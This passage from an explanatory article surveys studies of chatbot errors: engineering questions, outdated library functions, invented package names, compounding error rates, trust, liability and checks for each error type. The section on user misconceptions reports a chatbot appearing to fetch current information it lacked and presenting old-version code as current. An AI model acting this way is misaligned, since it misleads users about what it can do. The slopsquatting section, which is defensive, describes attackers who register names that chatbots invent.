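| False premises | Accepting a wrong assumption, or rejecting a right one | 55% | 87.5% |
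| Missing information | Answering without enough data, or declining despite having enough | 59% | 87.5% |
| All questions | | 39% | 73.5% |

The average of 39 percent depends heavily on the choice of models. Several were small open models, such as Gemma 3 12B, which got 21.5 percent. GPT-5.4 did best in every category, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since. The researchers also deliberately made the questions hard. A user of a current chatbot that can run code should therefore expect better results, although even GPT-5.4's 62.5 percent on operating limits is far too low for a safety check.

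The models had particular trouble noticing that a question could not be answered. They were right on 78 percent of the answerable questions in the missing-information category, but on only 41 percent of the unanswerable ones. One question describes a line without losses between two points with voltages of 1.00 and 1.01 units, and asks which way active power flows. The standard formula for the power flowing from point 1 to point 2 is

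$$P=\frac{V_1V_2}{X}\,\sin(\delta_1-\delta_2)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the voltages, $X$ is the line's reactance, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the phase angles, which describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each end. The direction of power flow depends on which angle is larger, and the question doesn't give the angles. A model that treats power as flowing from the higher voltage to the lower one will give a definite answer that the data does not support. The prompts did not encourage models to abstain.

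Chowdhury and colleagues then ran two experiments, giving GPT-5.4 feedback from a program that calculates power flows in one and verified information about the network in the other. Both significantly improved its results. An engineer can similarly use a chatbot to set up a calculation and engineering software to carry it out.

### Functions from the wrong version of a library

Programmers depend on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that change with each version. Large projects often stay on an old version because upgrading can break other code. For example, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, introduced "trapezoid" in version 2.0 to replace "trapz", a function that estimates the area under a curve. Code that uses the new name fails in NumPy 1.26.

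*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know which functions exist in which versions of a library. It covered 29 versions of the Python libraries NumPy, PyTorch and SciPy. For each version, it compared the official documentation with what the installed library contained, so a program can classify each answer by looking it up, without a human or AI judge. The right-hand column below applies the paper's categories to the NumPy example, for a program that needs version 1.26.

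| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The intended function | trapz |
| Invalid | A real function of that version, but not the intended one | cumsum |
| Anachronistic | A function that exists only in another version | trapezoid |
| Unknown | A name found in none of the versions studied | area_under_curve |

In one task, the models saw real code with a function call missing. The researchers added a description of the function with its name removed, then a line stating the required version. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but stating the version made no measurable difference.

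Because the description makes the programmer's goal clear, part of the gain from including it probably comes from a clearer question rather than better knowledge of the library. In this task, functions that never changed outnumbered those that did by about five to one, so the version could not have affected the answer for most functions. This makes any benefit from stating the version harder to detect.

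The functions that did change provide stronger evidence. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these than on stable functions, and the gap was widest for the newest library versions. Larger versions of Qwen 3.5 scored higher overall but showed the same decline. The researchers found that closeness to the models' knowledge cutoffs did not explain the decline.

Most errors involved a real function from the right library, so an editor that only checks whether a function exists would not catch them. The researchers gave the models no tools and no time to reason, but they argue that the results still matter for agents with access to documentation, because an agent has no reason to look up an outdated function that still runs, as was the case with Google's old software kits.

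### Invented packages and the attackers who register them

Programmers install libraries, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a chatbot invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name for free. An attacker can ask chatbots many programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malware under one of them. The next programmer who follows the chatbot's advice installs the malware. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

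An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, and attributed this to npm's larger and more fragmented set of names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on models from that year and found rates between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. Every model now had a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. One possible reason is that a Python package's name on PyPI can differ from its name in code. For example, a programmer installs "scikit-image" but writes "skimage" in the program.

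Even the model with the lowest rate mentioned invented names 1,098 times across 39,969 prompts, or about once every 36 prompts. There were 605 different names, so each came up fewer than two times on average. An attacker would look for the few that recur often. The study found that people had already registered some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. Models also still suggested names that had previously hosted malware.

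*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that programmers run on their own computers. A classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names they suggested, or 21.7 percent, as hallucinated. Only about half of the flagged names, or roughly 11 percent of all suggestions, were missing from PyPI. The classifier flagged the rest because their descriptions looked suspicious. For example, it flagged "pil", a lookalike of the widely used image library Pillow, 36 times.

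The classifier can be wrong, and one of the names it flagged, "taskgraph", belongs to a Mozilla project. Still, finding a suggested name in the registry is weak evidence that it is the intended package. People may have registered some of these names because they expected programmers to type them by mistake.

### Requests that assume an ability the chatbot lacks

A programmer who asks a chatbot for code using the latest version of a library assumes that the chatbot knows which version is the latest. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looks for such assumptions in 11,429 conversations about Python. The conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free service that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without web access or the ability to run code.

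The researchers found 450 conversations, about 4 percent, in which a user seemed to expect something the service could not do. Users expected it to open web pages, run programs, remember earlier sessions or know about things after its knowledge cutoff. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where the chatbot could most easily appear to do what the user expected. For example, it can write code for an old version and present it as current, because the result looks like any other code.

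The researchers could only infer users' beliefs from their messages, and some users may have been testing the service. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so some of these requests would no longer be mistakes. But abilities still differ between products with very similar chat windows.

### How small error rates add up

A chatbot that is usually right about one specification can still be unreliable for a long list. If each of $n$ specifications has a probability $p$ of being right, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole list is right is $p^n$. With 20 specifications that are each 97 percent reliable,

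$$0.97^{20}\approx 0.54$$

Nearly half of such lists would contain at least one error. To get 95 percent of 20-item lists completely right, a chatbot would need 99.7 percent accuracy on each item.

| Reliability of each specification | 5 specifications all right | 20 all right | 50 all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

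Errors often occur together. A chatbot that mistakes one laptop for another may get the weight, battery and price all wrong. In the extreme case, it picks the wrong product 3 percent of the time and makes no other errors. Each specification is then at least 97 percent reliable, and 97 percent of the lists are completely right, but the others may be wrong in almost every row. Real lists probably fall between this extreme and one where errors occur independently.

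The same arithmetic applies when people ask similar questions again and again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, gave 18 models 544 easy prompts in groups of four closely related ones. A typical prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers compared how often a model succeeds at least once with how often it succeeds every time. For four independent attempts that each have a probability $p$ of success, these are

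$$P(\text{at least once})=1-(1-p)^4,\qquad P(\text{every time})=p^4$$

At $p=0.9$, the model would succeed at least once in 99.99 percent of cases, but every time in only 66 percent.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they got at least one correct answer in every group of related prompts. But on average, they were consistently right across repeated attempts and related prompts for only 85.8 percent of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4 percent, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The weakest of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

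These figures don't carry over directly to product questions. Pictures accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and the researchers started from prompts that had made at least one of five models fail. For products, the closest figure is Product.ai's finding that the free version of Gemini contradicted itself 29 percent of the time when asked the same question again. A user who asks only once gets no hint that the next answer might be different.

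### What wrong answers do to trust

Chatbots can make buyers more confident whether or not the answers are right. The News International cites an Adobe survey of 5,000 customers in which 77 percent of those who had used AI for online shopping felt more confident about their purchase. Buyers may lose this confidence if they notice an error.

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two colleagues published in August 2026. They had 590 consumers from 15 European countries read a short scenario in which an AI assistant gave a product recommendation that was either accurate or contained a hallucination. Participants rated how far the assistant had fallen short of their expectations. The average rating was 4.48 after a hallucinated recommendation and 2.18 after an accurate one.

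People who felt more let down were more skeptical and lost more trust. Lower trust was associated with less intention to use the assistant again or buy the product, and more intention to criticize it to others. When the researchers accounted for the loss of trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions. *AI hallucinations in tourism* found a similar pattern among 1,004 participants. Errors in an AI travel plan made it seem less accurate, and therefore less useful and trustworthy, which made people less willing to follow it.

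Some participants in the shopping experiment also saw a notice about the AI system, but the notice did not significantly reduce the effect of the wrong answer. The researchers had earlier interviewed 25 consumers, who cared more about changes that would prevent the next error than about apologies.

The experiment measured intentions rather than purchases, and its participants were English speakers recruited online. Its results probably apply more to errors that people notice than to those they miss. A buyer who never finds out that a memory limit was wrong has no reason to trust the chatbot less, so trust is a poor measure of accuracy.

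### Who pays for a wrong answer

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) traces this liability to a February 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim.

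Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", rejected it and ordered the airline to pay. To the customer, the chatbot was part of the airline's service, like a page on its website.

The same reasoning could apply to a shop whose chatbot gives a wrong price or promises that a memory module fits a laptop. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. It also concerned a company's chatbot describing that company's own policy, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a general chatbot such as ChatGPT gives a wrong specification for another company's product. A buyer may then have no one to claim from, which makes it more important to check the specification before buying.

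### Checks for each kind of error

No single check catches every error, because each kind leaves different evidence.

| Possible error | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | Search the manufacturer's site for the exact name | Models sold only in some countries |
| Invented product | Look for it in the manufacturer's complete product list | Old products the list leaves out |
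| Mistaken identity | Compare the whole identifier, including suffixes | Different hardware revisions under one number |
| Wrong value | Find the value and its unit in the current datasheet | Values the datasheet doesn't give |
| Wrong price | Open the seller's page and check the configuration, currency, billing period and region | Discounts that depend on the customer |
| Wrong calculation | Repeat it in engineering software | Wrong input data |
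| Function from another version | Run tests with the project's exact library version | Code that runs but gives a different result |
| Invented or malicious package | Follow the installation link in the library's official documentation | Malware in a later update of the real package |

Ben Pines, a co-founder of BeSeenByAI, advises buyers to ask the chatbot where a price came from and then open the page it cites. Opening the page matters because a chatbot can cite a real page that doesn't contain the price.

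Dakota Nunley of Product.ai suggests using several chatbots or checking the manufacturer's website. The website is usually the better choice, because chatbots can make the same mistake. Suppose two chatbots each give the right price 85 percent of the time. Both quote the same outdated price on 10 percent of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 5 percent. Both are then right on 80 percent of questions, and they agree on 90 percent. When they agree, they are right 89 percent of the time (80 out of 90), which is only slightly better than asking one chatbot.

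Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. If two chatbots give different prices, either at least one is wrong or they are describing different configurations, and the buyer can look for the detail that explains the difference. Asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation can also reveal a conflict, but if the answer is the same, the chatbot may be repeating a mistake.

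Checking 20 specifications can take longer than reading the datasheet. A buyer with little time should start with those that would make the product unusable if wrong, such as a processor's socket or a power supply's voltage. If five specifications matter that much and each has an independent 97 percent chance of being correct, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Checking those five removes that risk. The chance of an error among the other 15 is still about 37 percent, but a wrong weight or color matters much less.
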